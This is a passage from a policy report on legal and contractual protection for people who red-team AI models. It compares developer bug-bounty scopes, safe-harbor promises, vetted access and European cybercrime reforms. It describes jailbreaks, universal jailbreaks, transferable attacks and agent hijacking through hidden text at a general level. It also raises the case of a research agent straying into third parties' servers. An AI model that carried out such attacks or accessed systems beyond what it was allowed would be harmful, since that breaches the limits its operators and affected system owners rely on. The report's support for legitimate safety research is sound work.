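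Which models researchers choose to test may be better evidence of deterrence than how much testing they do. Longpre and colleagues report that most independent testing concentrates on OpenAI's models and on Meta's downloadable Llama models. If fear of suspension drives that choice, the public knows too little about the other companies' products. But both would attract researchers even if no company ever closed an account, because Llama lets researchers examine a model's internal workings, which they often need to do, and OpenAI has an enormous number of users.

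The choice of remedy also depends on whether researchers have been harmed or only fear harm. Someone who wrongly believes that an ordinary jailbreak will lead to prosecution needs clear advice, which is easier to provide than a new law. The fear may still do damage before the advice arrives, especially if a cautious university lawyer shares it. Losing an account is a real harm, but anti-hacking reform would not repair it.

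For Project A, the study of chatbot jailbreaks, the evidence therefore supports protecting researchers from account closure more than from prosecution. There is little evidence on Project C, because no reported case involves a research team whose agent accidentally accessed a third party's server. The evidence on Project B still comes mainly from Thorn's account and the British government's admission that the law blocks tests for abuse images.

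Better evidence would have to come from people who considered a project, whether or not they went ahead. Universities could count the proposals that their legal offices stopped or changed, without naming the researchers. Economists could compare how many outside studies of a company's models appeared before and after it adopted a safe harbor, using companies without one as a control group. The comparison would be imperfect, since a company that welcomes researchers may attract them in other ways too, but it would measure research output rather than opinions.

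## Company safe harbors, vetted access and licensed auditors

A developer can remove most of a jailbreak researcher's legal risk, without new legislation, by publishing a promise not to take legal action. Most leading developers have made such a promise to people who look for security bugs. But their public bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, exclude ordinary jailbreaks. Researchers who want explicit permission to work on those usually have to apply for it and accept the developer's conditions.

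### What the 2024 proposal asked of each side

Longpre and colleagues drafted model commitments for companies and researchers, based on American law. Under their legal safe harbor, a company would not threaten or sue good-faith researchers who followed its disclosure policy, the published rules for testing its systems and reporting flaws. The company would treat the testing as authorised under the CFAA, give up any Section 1201 claim and waive the terms of service that forbid the work. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would confirm that the researcher had acted in good faith. The promise would cover every kind of output that the company's usage policy prohibits, so it would include jailbreaks.

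Under the technical safe harbor, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, restore any it suspended by mistake, and offer an appeal. It would also commit not to limit research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests. Without that commitment, a company could welcome tests of its hate speech filter but obstruct a project on copyright.

Researchers would have to stay within the listed systems, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not disrupt the service or deliberately look at other people's data. A researcher who came across such data would have to stop, report it and delete every copy.

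Longpre and colleagues considered it most important that the company not be the only judge of good faith. A court would decide in a lawsuit, but too slowly to help someone who has lost an account in the middle of a project, so the paper offers two alternatives. Universities or charities could vet researchers in advance, give them access through traceable keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Alternatively, the company could run an appeals process with published criteria, deadlines and reasons for its decisions, preferably under outside review.

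Advance vetting would work well for a professor whose university takes part, but less well for an unaffiliated researcher, who would need a sponsor willing to take responsibility for the work. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies might choose only a few partners. Anyone can use an appeals process, but researchers remain without access while they wait.

The proposal had some early effect. After reading a draft, OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include "academic model safety research", although it was unclear what that phrase covered. Longpre and colleagues noted that Cohere, a smaller developer, allowed adversarial attacks on its system but made no explicit legal promise. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) then made the case to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, noting that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

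### HackerOne's standard promise

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* gives companies a ready-made legal safe harbor. It covers testing for a "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broader than the Justice Department's "security flaw" and includes harmful answers. A company that adopts it promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even if they bypass its protective measures. Withholding findings for payment or copying a system to build a competing product may fall outside the definition of good faith.

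The protection applies to research "reported to us while this program is active", so a company could argue that it excludes a test that found nothing to report, or one that ended after the programme closed. HackerOne itself warns in its guidance that tying protection to terms accepted at submission can leave earlier testing in doubt. It also tells companies and researchers who disagree about good faith to consult best practice, but it appoints nobody to decide. Consulting best practice may work for software bugs, but Longpre and colleagues found that researchers differed even on whether to publish jailbreak prompts.

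Adopting the promise does not add any system to a company's programme either, so a company could display the badge while leaving its main chatbot off the list of systems to test.

It is hard to tell who has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor, and no leading developer appears to have announced that it has. HackerOne's January announcement named Anthropic and several other large organisations, but as customers, not adopters. New programmes include HackerOne's older safe harbor for software research by default, whereas companies have to select the AI version. Anthropic's earlier disclosure programme, now closed, included the older safe harbor. In the May 2026 record of Anthropic's current bounty, the fields for both safe harbors are blank, which could mean that Anthropic declined them or that nobody filled in the fields.

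The only available count concerns the older promise. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), from the maker of an automated hacking tool, found it in 171 of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account. The source is weak because the maker keeps its data private and the post, dated May 6, describes a May 11 rule change as past. Its findings on automation still matter because researchers often use software to generate thousands of jailbreaks. By pwnkit's count, 131 programmes banned automated testing and only two expressly allowed it.

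### What six developers cover

Anthropic's approach is typical. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows the policy, but the policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". The newer bounty terms also put jailbreaks out of scope. In both documents, Anthropic still asks people to email it about any jailbreaks they find, and its *Voluntary commitments* page lists this as one of its channels for outside reports. Anthropic seems very unlikely to sue someone for sending such a report, but a cautious university lawyer would notice that neither document permits the testing needed to find a jailbreak.

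OpenAI has gone furthest in paying for safety flaws that are not conventional security bugs. Its Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March, covers attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to evade account restrictions (OpenAI, 2026). The program excludes ordinary jailbreaks, though OpenAI may pay for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix.

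Google likewise excludes jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment problems from its AI bug bounty programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* explains that Google asks users to report them from inside the product. The scope may have narrowed, since Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) listed "prompt attacks" among the discoveries Google accepted in July 2025.

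Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* does not cover harmful content or attempts to extract the assistant's hidden instructions. Meta wants reports of privacy and security flaws in its language models, such as ways to recover training data. xAI directs jailbreak reports to a safety team and security bugs to its HackerOne programme. The contact file that gives these directions contains no promise about legal action.

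| Company | What the public bounty covers | Ordinary jailbreaks and harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Out of scope; reports welcome by email |
| Google | Security and abuse flaws in AI products | Out of scope; users report them in the product |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, including extraction of training data | Not included |
| Microsoft | Security flaws in Copilot | Out of scope; reports accepted as "AI derived harm" |
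| OpenAI | Agent hijacking, proprietary leaks and account controls, besides security bugs | Out of scope, with case-by-case exceptions |
| xAI | Product security bugs | Reports go to a separate safety address |

Companies have a fair reason not to pay for every jailbreak, since the prompts that might work are endless and many have no separate fix. That doesn't justify withholding a promise not to sue, which costs almost nothing. But companies put payment terms and legal protections in the same document, so the list of flaws eligible for payment tends to limit the legal protection too. Microsoft's terms, for example, make content problems ineligible for payment but leave unclear whether testers who look for them are legally protected.

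Meta invites reports on extracting training data, and OpenAI invites reports on evading account bans. Both are among the riskier tests under anti-hacking law. Ordinary jailbreaks are legally safer but usually fall outside such programmes.

### Good faith and the tester's account

The main complaint of 2024, that companies themselves decide whether researchers qualify for protection, still stands. Anthropic keeps the "sole determination" of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Under Meta's *Terms & conditions*, the promise not to sue applies only if Meta finds that the researcher complied with all the rules. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated on November 20, 2026, let Microsoft alone decide whether a violation was accidental and in good faith, though Microsoft says it gives significant weight to whether the researcher asked first.

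This discretion may matter less in court. Meta and Microsoft also state that they authorise research within their rules, so if either later brought a CFAA claim, the researcher could ask a judge to decide whether the work had followed those rules, regardless of the company's view. But few researchers would want to test that argument, and the discretion matters most when a finding embarrasses the company judging it.

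None of the promises from HackerOne, Anthropic, Meta or Microsoft expressly guarantees that a tester's account will stay open. HackerOne, Meta and Microsoft offer limited waivers of their terms, which would make it awkward to suspend someone for breaking those terms, but an automated system can suspend the account before anybody considers the waiver. The lack of a guarantee is a serious omission because account closure is the best-documented harm to AI testers.

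A developer could label researchers' accounts and have a human review any suspected of jailbreaking before suspending them. This would not be difficult, since companies already use similar labels. Anthropic requires bounty hunters to register with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne name to each request, and Microsoft asks testers to put a particular string of letters in their account names where possible. Anyone can copy a string of letters, so the label would have to be tied to a registered account. Researchers would also sometimes need to repeat tests without the label to check that the system treated them like ordinary customers.

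Confidentiality rules can also deter researchers. Microsoft requires people who report a flaw through its bounty program to keep it confidential until the company has fixed it, and to withhold details that would help attackers for another 30 days. A researcher who sets Microsoft a deadline loses the bounty. Under the 2024 proposal, a researcher could normally publish after an agreed period even if the company had done nothing. This difference matters for jailbreaks because a developer may never completely fix one.

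### What a company cannot promise

A company can promise not to report researchers to the police, as Microsoft does, but it cannot stop a prosecutor who learns of the work some other way. The company's consent also does not help a researcher charged over illegal images.

Third parties are also free to sue. Microsoft has gone unusually far to reduce this risk. Before sharing a report with another company affected by the flaw, it gets that company's written commitment not to sue the researcher or go to the police. It also withholds the researcher's name unless the researcher consents in writing. These precautions help when the third party first learns of the test from Microsoft, but not when it has already found the intrusion in its own logs.

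Even a chatbot conversation can involve more than one company. When people find flaws in an OpenAI model through Copilot, Microsoft tells them to report the flaws to OpenAI, and Microsoft cannot waive OpenAI's rights. A researcher may not know which company's safeguard failed until after the test.

A company's safe harbor may also not survive a change of policy or ownership. Microsoft and Anthropic may both change their terms at any time, although Anthropic keeps flaws that researchers have already disclosed under the policy in force at the time. If an investor buys all the shares in a developer, the developer remains bound by its existing commitments, whereas someone who buys only its models and servers generally takes on just the obligations in the deal. Testing done before a sale should still count as authorised, because the owner at the time allowed it, but future testing depends on the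 new owner. Twitter's change of ownership in 2022 is a warning, since X began suing its critics the following year.

### What NIST and the European Code ask for

Official bodies have asked developers to do more for outside researchers than most developers do. Practice 6.4 of NIST's 2025 draft guidance on the misuse of AI models recommends a safe harbor for outside safety research. The guidance is voluntary, so a researcher could cite it to a company but could not enforce it.

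The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more force. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the code's rules on evaluation. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the signatory can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get access to the model's internal workings and to a version with the fewest safeguards, which is far more access than paying customers get.

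The Code's final text, from July 2025, also contains something close to both halves of the 2024 proposal. In the measure on monitoring models after release, signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators for their tests or published findings. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

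This is the strongest promise any of these developers has made to outside testers. Its main limitation is that signatories choose which evaluators get this access, under criteria they publish themselves, so it may not help a researcher who has only a paid account. Meta declined to sign the Code.

### Testing by application

Developers are more generous to people they have vetted. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI runs a network of outside red-teamers, selected by application, and commissions them as it sees fit, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for biological risks into a permanent private programme. The programme pays $50,000, double the earlier reward, for a universal jailbreak, which defeats the model's safeguards across a whole set of dangerous questions.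 Applicants give their affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a similar invitation-only scheme, which tested the filters that Anthropic uses against dangerous requests. When that scheme ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a new one and continued to take applications. It also began letting people without an invitation report universal jailbreaks on biological threats.

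Private programmes let researchers do work that an ordinary customer could not safely do. They also let the developer decide what researchers test. A bounty hunter who attacks OpenAI's prepared biological challenge can show that the safeguards fail on it, but has no say in whether the challenge covers the right dangers. The non-disclosure agreement may then keep the public from learning how easy the attack was.

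Another reason cyber research needs vetted access is that filters block defenders along with criminals, as Hugging Face found in July. A company in an emergency would benefit from already having approval to use a model version that refuses less.

However, the developer's approval may not be enough. In June 2026, after Amazon's jailbreak report, the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it later lifted. While such controls are in force, a developer cannot give a foreign tester access they prohibit, even if it has vetted that person thoroughly. Teams with members in several countries are especially exposed, and they cannot plan around restrictions that are imposed and lifted within months.

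### Licensed and outside auditors

Legislators and officials have shown more interest in auditors than in independent researchers. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. At the federal level, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements a voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September.

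These measures should increase outside testing done with the developer's permission, but they do not help anyone the developer has not engaged. Auditors who depend on the developer for their next contract also have a reason to be lenient, which is a long-standing problem in financial auditing.

Licensing could help if someone other than the developer issued the licences, such as an accrediting body of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose. That body could admit small groups and individuals with a strong record. But if it set entry requirements so high that only large firms applied, licensing would formalise the present inequality.

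### Whether vetting should be the rule

Critics of vetting say it rewards connections. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its access programmes, and that other applicants sometimes heard nothing. That evidence is informal. Academics fared better than independent researchers in the 2017 permission experiment in software security, which is consistent with this criticism, but the experiment was very small.

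The case for vetting depends on what a successful test produces. An open safe harbor lets people test first and justify themselves later. This is reasonable when the test produces insults, biased answers or copyrighted cartoons, because a dishonest tester gains little and the company can still act afterwards. It is a poor way to handle usable instructions for making a pathogen, because nobody can take them back if the tester is later found to have acted in bad faith.

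Even then, vetting need not cover all jailbreak research. The division of labour that suits tests for abuse images would work here too. Outsiders could look for universal jailbreaks using fairly harmless questions, and a vetted team could try those jailbreaks on dangerous questions.

Developers have sensibly built private programmes for the most dangerous tests, but they have not made a clear public promise to protect people who run ordinary ones. Nobody should need an invitation to test whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women.

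### Projects A and C under current policies

The researcher in Project A, who studies jailbreaks through a paid account, would probably find that the developer welcomes the results but has not clearly authorised the work. The practical course is to describe the plan to the company and ask for written permission before starting. Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft all invite such questions. If the company does not answer, the researcher's legal position is no worse, but the request has drawn attention to an account that the company can close.

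HackerOne's AI safe harbor would solve most of the legal problem if the developer adopted it and listed its chatbot as a system to test. The researcher would still need a separate commitment from the developer on account suspensions. Vetting would add little unless the project moved on to weapons or other dangerous subjects.

OpenAI's safety bounty is the closest fit among the six for Project C, in which a university team tests an AI agent that may enter other companies' systems. The bounty pays for an attack that hijacks an agent only if the attack works at least half the time, so a rare failure with terrible consequences might earn nothing. OpenAI also requires tests of the connections between agents and outside tools to comply with the terms of any third party involved. The team would have to read those terms before starting, and the test could still fall outside the rules if the agent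 entered a system the team hadn't expected.

A licence or an embedded position at the developer would not change this, because the developer has no authority over other people's servers. The team could instead ask the owners of a few live websites for written permission and block the agent from reaching anything else. This test would cover less than one on the open internet but would be more realistic than one on imitation sites, and each owner would know in advance whom to call if the agent misbehaved.

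## What happened when software security researchers were given protection

Software security researchers have faced many of the laws that now worry AI testers, and over the past decade several governments have given them protection. American officials relaxed the ban on breaking digital locks in 2015 and told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith research. Belgium and Portugal later changed their criminal law. These reforms are the closest available test of how legal protection affects people who attack systems to fix them. They caused little visible harm, but nobody has measured how much extra research they produced.

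### The copyright exemption

The Librarian of Congress first exempted security research from Section 1201 in October 2015, but the conditions excluded much of that research. *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, by TLPC, a University of Colorado law clinic that later argued for changes, explains that the exemption covered consumer devices, land vehicles and some medical implants, but not aircraft electronics or traffic controls. Researchers had to work in a "controlled environment", which suggested a laboratory, and had to wait a year before testing anything except voting machines.

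Researchers also lost the exemption if their work violated "any applicable law", according to the text that the security company Rapid7 (2015) published. In theory, a researcher who accidentally broke an electrical code could face a claim under Section 1201.

In 2018 the Librarian dropped the limits on devices and required an environment "designed to avoid any harm" instead of a controlled one, but kept the condition that research not violate other laws. That condition lasted until 2021, when the Justice Department supported replacement wording that Rapid7 (2021) had proposed. Researchers who break another law can now keep their protection under Section 1201, but the current text, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*, states that eligibility is "not a safe harbor from, or defense to, liability under other applicable laws". GitHub's *The Copyright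 Office expands your security research rights* (2021) notes that the exemption also doesn't cover distributing tools that break digital locks.

Supporters needed six years and three rulemakings to turn a narrow exemption into a broadly usable one. An early exemption for AI research might need as much revision, particularly if its drafters consider only today's chatbots.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

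Since May 2022, federal prosecutors have had instructions that they "should decline prosecution" under the CFAA if the evidence shows that a defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The Department of Justice took its definition of such research from the Register of Copyrights, so the slow work on Section 1201 also shaped criminal policy. Unlike the copyright rule, the department's definition mentions online services, which helps AI testers because most leading models run on their developers' servers.

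Other parts of the policy protect people whether or not they are researchers. Prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding authorized access just for breaking the terms of a service, such as a commercial chatbot, that lets the public register without human approval. For that charge, a boundary inside a computer counts only if code or configuration creates it. A prosecutor who wants to bring such a charge against the advice of the department's computer crime section needs approval from the office of the deputy attorney general.

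Jailbreak researchers face two problems. A technical safeguard can help prove that a defendant knew access was unauthorised, even if it failed to keep anyone out. Once a researcher has received and understood a clear written order to stop, the department will treat any later access as unauthorised. That researcher would then have to rely on the good-faith clause, which covers only a "security flaw or vulnerability".

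The policy also "may not be relied upon to create a right or benefit" that a court would enforce. A defendant cannot get a charge dismissed by showing that a prosecutor ignored the policy, and a new administration could withdraw it without an act of Congress.

### National laws in Europe

Since February 15, 2023, Belgium has given people who meet its conditions a defence to hacking charges, even if the organisation they tested never consented, according to Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025). A law that took effect in October 2024 limited the defence to a list of offences, mostly involving computers and telecommunications. Chambers and Partners notes that the list does not include breaking into a building to reach a server.

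Portugal published a similar law in December 2025, and it took effect on April 3, 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues' *New legal framework for cybersecurity*. The table compares Belgium's conditions, as set out by the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (the national agency that receives the reports), with Portugal's, as listed in Woolslayer's *A Safer Future for Security Research* (2025).

| Condition | Belgium | Portugal |
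|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Short notice within 24 hours of discovery and full notice within 72, to the organisation and the agency | Immediately, to the system's owner, the data holder and the national authority |
| Money | No attempt to sell the finding, unless the parties agreed on payment beforehand | No improper financial gain |
| Methods ruled out | Malware, phishing, social engineering, service disruption, password theft | Much the same |
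| Data | Delete within a reasonable time after the report | Delete within ten days of the flaw being fixed |

The condition on money could matter a great deal to people who live on bug bounties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* describes it as a ban on acting for "economic advantage", which is stricter than Woolslayer's description. Portuguese courts will have to decide whether an ordinary bounty counts as such an advantage.

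Belgian researchers also may not publicly identify the organisation or the flaw without the agency's consent, although they may assume it has no objection if it does not answer a formal request within 90 days. In return, the agency, rather than the company, checks whether they kept to the conditions, and the courts make the final decision. The protection applies only under Belgian law and to systems located in Belgium. Researchers need a written agreement before testing the systems of the police, the defence ministry and some other sensitive bodies.

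The Netherlands has relied on prosecutors' discretion. Since 2013, prosecutors have considered whether a hacker acted in the public interest, whether the intrusion was proportionate, and whether the hacker had a less intrusive way to show the problem. In 2020 they concluded that the security researcher Victor Gevers had guessed the password to Donald Trump's Twitter account, but they did not charge him because they found he had behaved as an ethical hacker should. Twitter said it had no evidence of the intrusion.

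Germany has not completed its reform. A draft from the Bundesministerium der Justiz (2024), the federal justice ministry, would have separated security research from crime while raising the penalties for serious attacks, including some on critical infrastructure. The governing coalition collapsed that November, before parliament could pass the draft. *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (2025), a lobbying entry from the German digital industry association Bitkom, was still current in June 2026 and urges the new government to resume the reform. Claudia Plattner, who heads the federal cybersecurity agency, has said that someone who reports a flaw "shouldn't be prosecuted", according to heise online's *Hacker Paragraph*. In August, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), a computing society, still complained that the criminal code prevents outsiders from reporting flaws responsibly.

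German security researchers have reason to fear prosecution. In January 2024, a court in Jülich fined a freelance programmer €3,000 for entering a company's database with a password he had found in its software, even though he then helped expose the leak of customer data. Belgian rules might have given him a defence if he had reported the vulnerability in time and looked at no more data than necessary.

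### What researchers report since the reforms

There appears to be no public count of good-faith researchers charged before and after 2022, or of cases that prosecutors dropped because of the policy. There may have been few cases to drop, since Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said when announcing the policy that the Department of Justice had "never been interested in prosecuting good-faith computer security research". If so, the policy must have helped mainly by reassuring researchers.

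The protection seems to have reassured some researchers. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, whose business depends on outside testers, told CyberScoop that the policy gave researchers "the comfort to be able to do the testing". HackerOne had pressed the department to explain how the policy applied to AI, and turned to its own AI safe harbor when no further guidance came.

*Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) is the best account of what still worries researchers. Park and Thomas discussed 130 projects and incidents with 36 researchers in the United States and Britain, and also interviewed eight professionals who help researchers in legal trouble. The interviews ran from November 2024 to January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets*, a summary by Disclose.io. Some researchers had abandoned projects, and others were withholding flaws they were afraid to report. Three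 said that buyers had offered "life-changing money" for stockpiles of unreported flaws.

*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that researchers mentioned contract law far more often than any other legal risk, followed by the CFAA and then the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The copyright exemption did not always reassure researchers. Some doubted that recent improvements would last, because many depend on informal decisions or non-binding guidance, as the charging policy does.

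That ranking may reflect progress, or it may reflect which researchers and incidents Park and Thomas studied. Some years earlier, two researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology interviewed twenty security researchers, and the CFAA and the copyright act stood out as sources of legal risk, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*. The later prominence of contract law would make sense if officials had reduced the statutory risks but left terms of service alone. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* describes the older legal risks as "in some respects considerably improved". But Park and Thomas also interviewed people who study social media, where terms of service are a constant problem. They also selected researchers who had faced legal risks, and the incidents in their study go back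 more than thirty years, to long before any of the reforms.

In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Blaze and Bellovin told the Copyright Office in August 2026 that copyright holders had continued to threaten one of them over research on voting systems. The threats continued even though the two professors had helped win the original copyright exemption in 2015. They said they also knew of software makers that had threatened journalists. Michael Specter, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote in his own petition that "bad actors continue to use the threat of litigation" against researchers, and named the copyright act as a continuing concern.

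These are sworn statements, and the threats they describe are believable. But petitioners have to show that researchers still need the exemption, so they have no reason to report that threats have become rarer. The petitions are better evidence that people use the exemption. Blaze and Bellovin say that the Voting Village, an annual event at the DEF CON hacking conference where participants attack real voting machines, will continue if the exemption does.

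Nobody opposed renewing the exemption in 2021, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021). A trade association of vehicle suppliers, whose members' products researchers take apart, supported renewal. It said the exemption had encouraged innovation while reducing risks to intellectual property and safety. An industry group had little to gain from praising a rule that was hurting its members, so this is fairly good evidence that the protection did little harm.

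### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

The CVE catalogue, the main public list of software flaws, gained about 6,500 entries in 2016 and more than 14,000 in 2017. Much of this increase probably came from a change in procedure, because the catalogue's managers had begun letting many more organisations add entries. The one-year delay in the copyright exemption had also ended in October 2016, but it would be easy to give the exemption too much credit, since researchers can find most of the listed flaws without breaking a digital lock.

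Bug bounties were also changing researchers' behaviour. Google and Facebook were paying for bug reports well before 2015, and companies that run bounties for others grew quickly afterwards. Bounties pay researchers and usually give them permission to test. In 2020 the US government ordered civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies, which increased the number of policies without any change in the law on hacking. The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren* a year before the charging policy, so it is hard to tell which reassured researchers more.

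AI has made the counts even harder to interpret. Reported vulnerabilities worldwide rose by 25% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to the Gesellschaft für Informatik. Anthropic alone reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had fixed 97 of them when Park and Thomas wrote their paper. *Policy Pulse* (2026), Disclose.io's weekly bulletin, cites an estimate that clearing the backlog of AI-discovered flaws would take about 2.4 years at the current pace. A study of Portugal's new law would have to separate the law's effect from the increase in reports due to AI.

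Belgium offers a better chance of a fair test because its law changed in February 2023, before the flood, while Germany's stayed the same. Economists could compare how many outsiders reported flaws to organisations in the two countries, excluding paid bounties. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, so for now the case for protection rests more on its low cost than on any proven increase in research.

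### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

Protection may have more drawbacks for AI research than it had for software security research, because the conduct is different. It is usually clear how software should behave, and hardly anyone would defend a login page that accepts the wrong password. Whether a chatbot's answer is harmful can depend on who asked and why, and developers disagree about where to draw the line. This makes the American protections, which depend on there being a security flaw, a poor fit for AI. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused to create an exemption for research on AI trustworthiness.

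The Belgian definition might apply more broadly. It covers a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and EU cybersecurity law defines a cyber threat to include events that could harm a system's users or other people. A lawyer could argue that a model that gives dangerous instructions in response to a clever prompt has such a susceptibility. The argument is harder to make for a chatbot that gives women worse medical advice, since nobody is exploiting anything.

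Repairs to AI systems are also less certain. A software company can correct the faulty code and rerun the old attack to check that it fails, but an AI developer may block one version of a jailbreak while a reworded version still works. This is a problem for the usual arrangement in software security, in which researchers keep quiet for a fixed period while the company prepares a patch. If no complete patch is coming, publishing after a short embargo releases a working attack, while an indefinite embargo hides the problem from the public. Portugal's rule on data would also be hard to apply, because its ten days start only when somebody has fixed the flaw.

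A researcher who reports an attack to one AI developer and waits for its fix before publishing may still expose companies that never received the report. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) showed that attacks developed on downloadable models also worked on commercial chatbots from several developers.

### Adapting the disclosure rules

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues argued that disclosure practice should be adapted to these differences, not abandoned. They want researchers to use standard reports that make AI flaws easier to reproduce and rank, and developers to run disclosure programmes that cover far more than security bugs and include a legal safe harbor. Because some attacks work on several models, they also want a way to send one report to everyone whose system has the flaw.

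Software security has faced similar difficulties. *Policy Pulse* describes seven flaws in FatFs, a small file-handling program built into cameras, drones and industrial controllers. The program's maintainer did not respond, so every manufacturer that uses it has to fix the flaws itself. A researcher with a jailbreak that works on five chatbots is in a similar position. In June 2026 about twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared team that handles flaw reports for important open-source projects. Akrites does not deal with jailbreaks, but it shows that competing AI developers will share a disclosure process when they see a common threat.

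The reply is convincing about reporting and legal protection, which can both work even when a flaw cannot be fully fixed. Belgium's law protects a researcher who reports promptly and behaves proportionately, whatever the company does next. The reply is less convincing about publication, because the software security practice of publishing full details after a deadline suits only jailbreaks with fairly harmless results. For jailbreaks on dangerous subjects, researchers should be able to publish that the failure exists and how often it occurs, while sharing the working prompts only with developers and vetted testers.

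### Applying the software protections to AI tests

The charging policy already makes federal prosecution unlikely in Project A, the study of chatbot jailbreaks through a paid account. But neither the policy nor the copyright exemption affects contract claims, the type of risk researchers mentioned most to Park and Thomas.

None of these protections covers Project B. Belgium's list of excused offences does not include making or possessing abuse images, and the American measures concern only access.

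Belgium's approach is most relevant to Project C, in which an AI agent may enter a stranger's server, because it can protect a researcher without the server owner's agreement. But it only protects people who are looking for a vulnerability in the system they enter. The university team is studying whether its own agent obeys instructions, and an agent that keeps exploring after finding a way in would go beyond what is proportionate. The team could report the weakness within 24 hours and argue that it found the weakness by accident, but a court might not accept this, and the argument would not help if the server were in another country. A law written for agent research could excuse an unintended intrusion if the team had taken reasonable precautions, stopped the agent at once and told the owner. It could still require the team to pay for any damage.

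## The record of no-action letters

Under the US charging policy and Belgium's criminal defence, researchers must judge for themselves whether a plan qualifies. With a no-action letter, they would know before they start. American financial regulators have issued such letters for decades, mostly to companies that, unlike most AI testers, have lawyers and a product that changes little from year to year.

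### From request to reply

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, runs the best-known no-action procedure. Anyone unsure whether a plan would break securities law can write to its staff. The SEC's *Division of Trading and Markets No-Action, Exemptive, and Interpretive Letters* lists what a request must contain. The request must name the people or companies involved, because the staff do not answer questions about unnamed parties or hypothetical situations. It must also give all necessary facts, keep to the problem, and explain why the writer thinks there is a problem and what the answer should be.

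If SEC staff grant a no-action request, they reply that they would not recommend enforcement action on the facts described, according to the SEC's *No-Action Letters*. An SEC rule, *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications*, generally makes both the request and the reply public. A requester who wants confidentiality must ask for it in a separate letter and give a legal reason.

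The promise comes from the staff, not the commissioners who head the agency. Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, stressed that staff views are nonbinding and that only the Commission makes rules with the force of law, as Davis Polk's *SEC Chairman Clarifies Role of SEC Staff Views and Statements* reports. A letter does not stop a private investor from suing or another agency from investigating, and it gives no protection if the facts differ from those stated.

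Those who oppose a no-action request have little part in the procedure. In *Amalgamated Clothing and Textile Workers Union v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the SEC's staff told a company that they would not recommend action if it left a union's proposal out of the materials it sent shareholders. They told the union that their rules did not specifically provide for a shareholder's response, though they would ordinarily consider one. If an agency wrote no-action letters for AI testers, developers would be in the union's position and would probably demand a bigger say.

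### How letters became informal rules

The SEC's *Division of Corporation Finance No-Action, Interpretive and Exemptive Letters* sorts past letters by rule and subject, from tender offers to asset-backed securities. A lawyer whose client has a similar plan can look up an earlier answer and may not need to ask again. The client has no promise of its own, but it can see how the staff interpret the rule, so a whole industry can use guidance that one applicant paid a lawyer to request.

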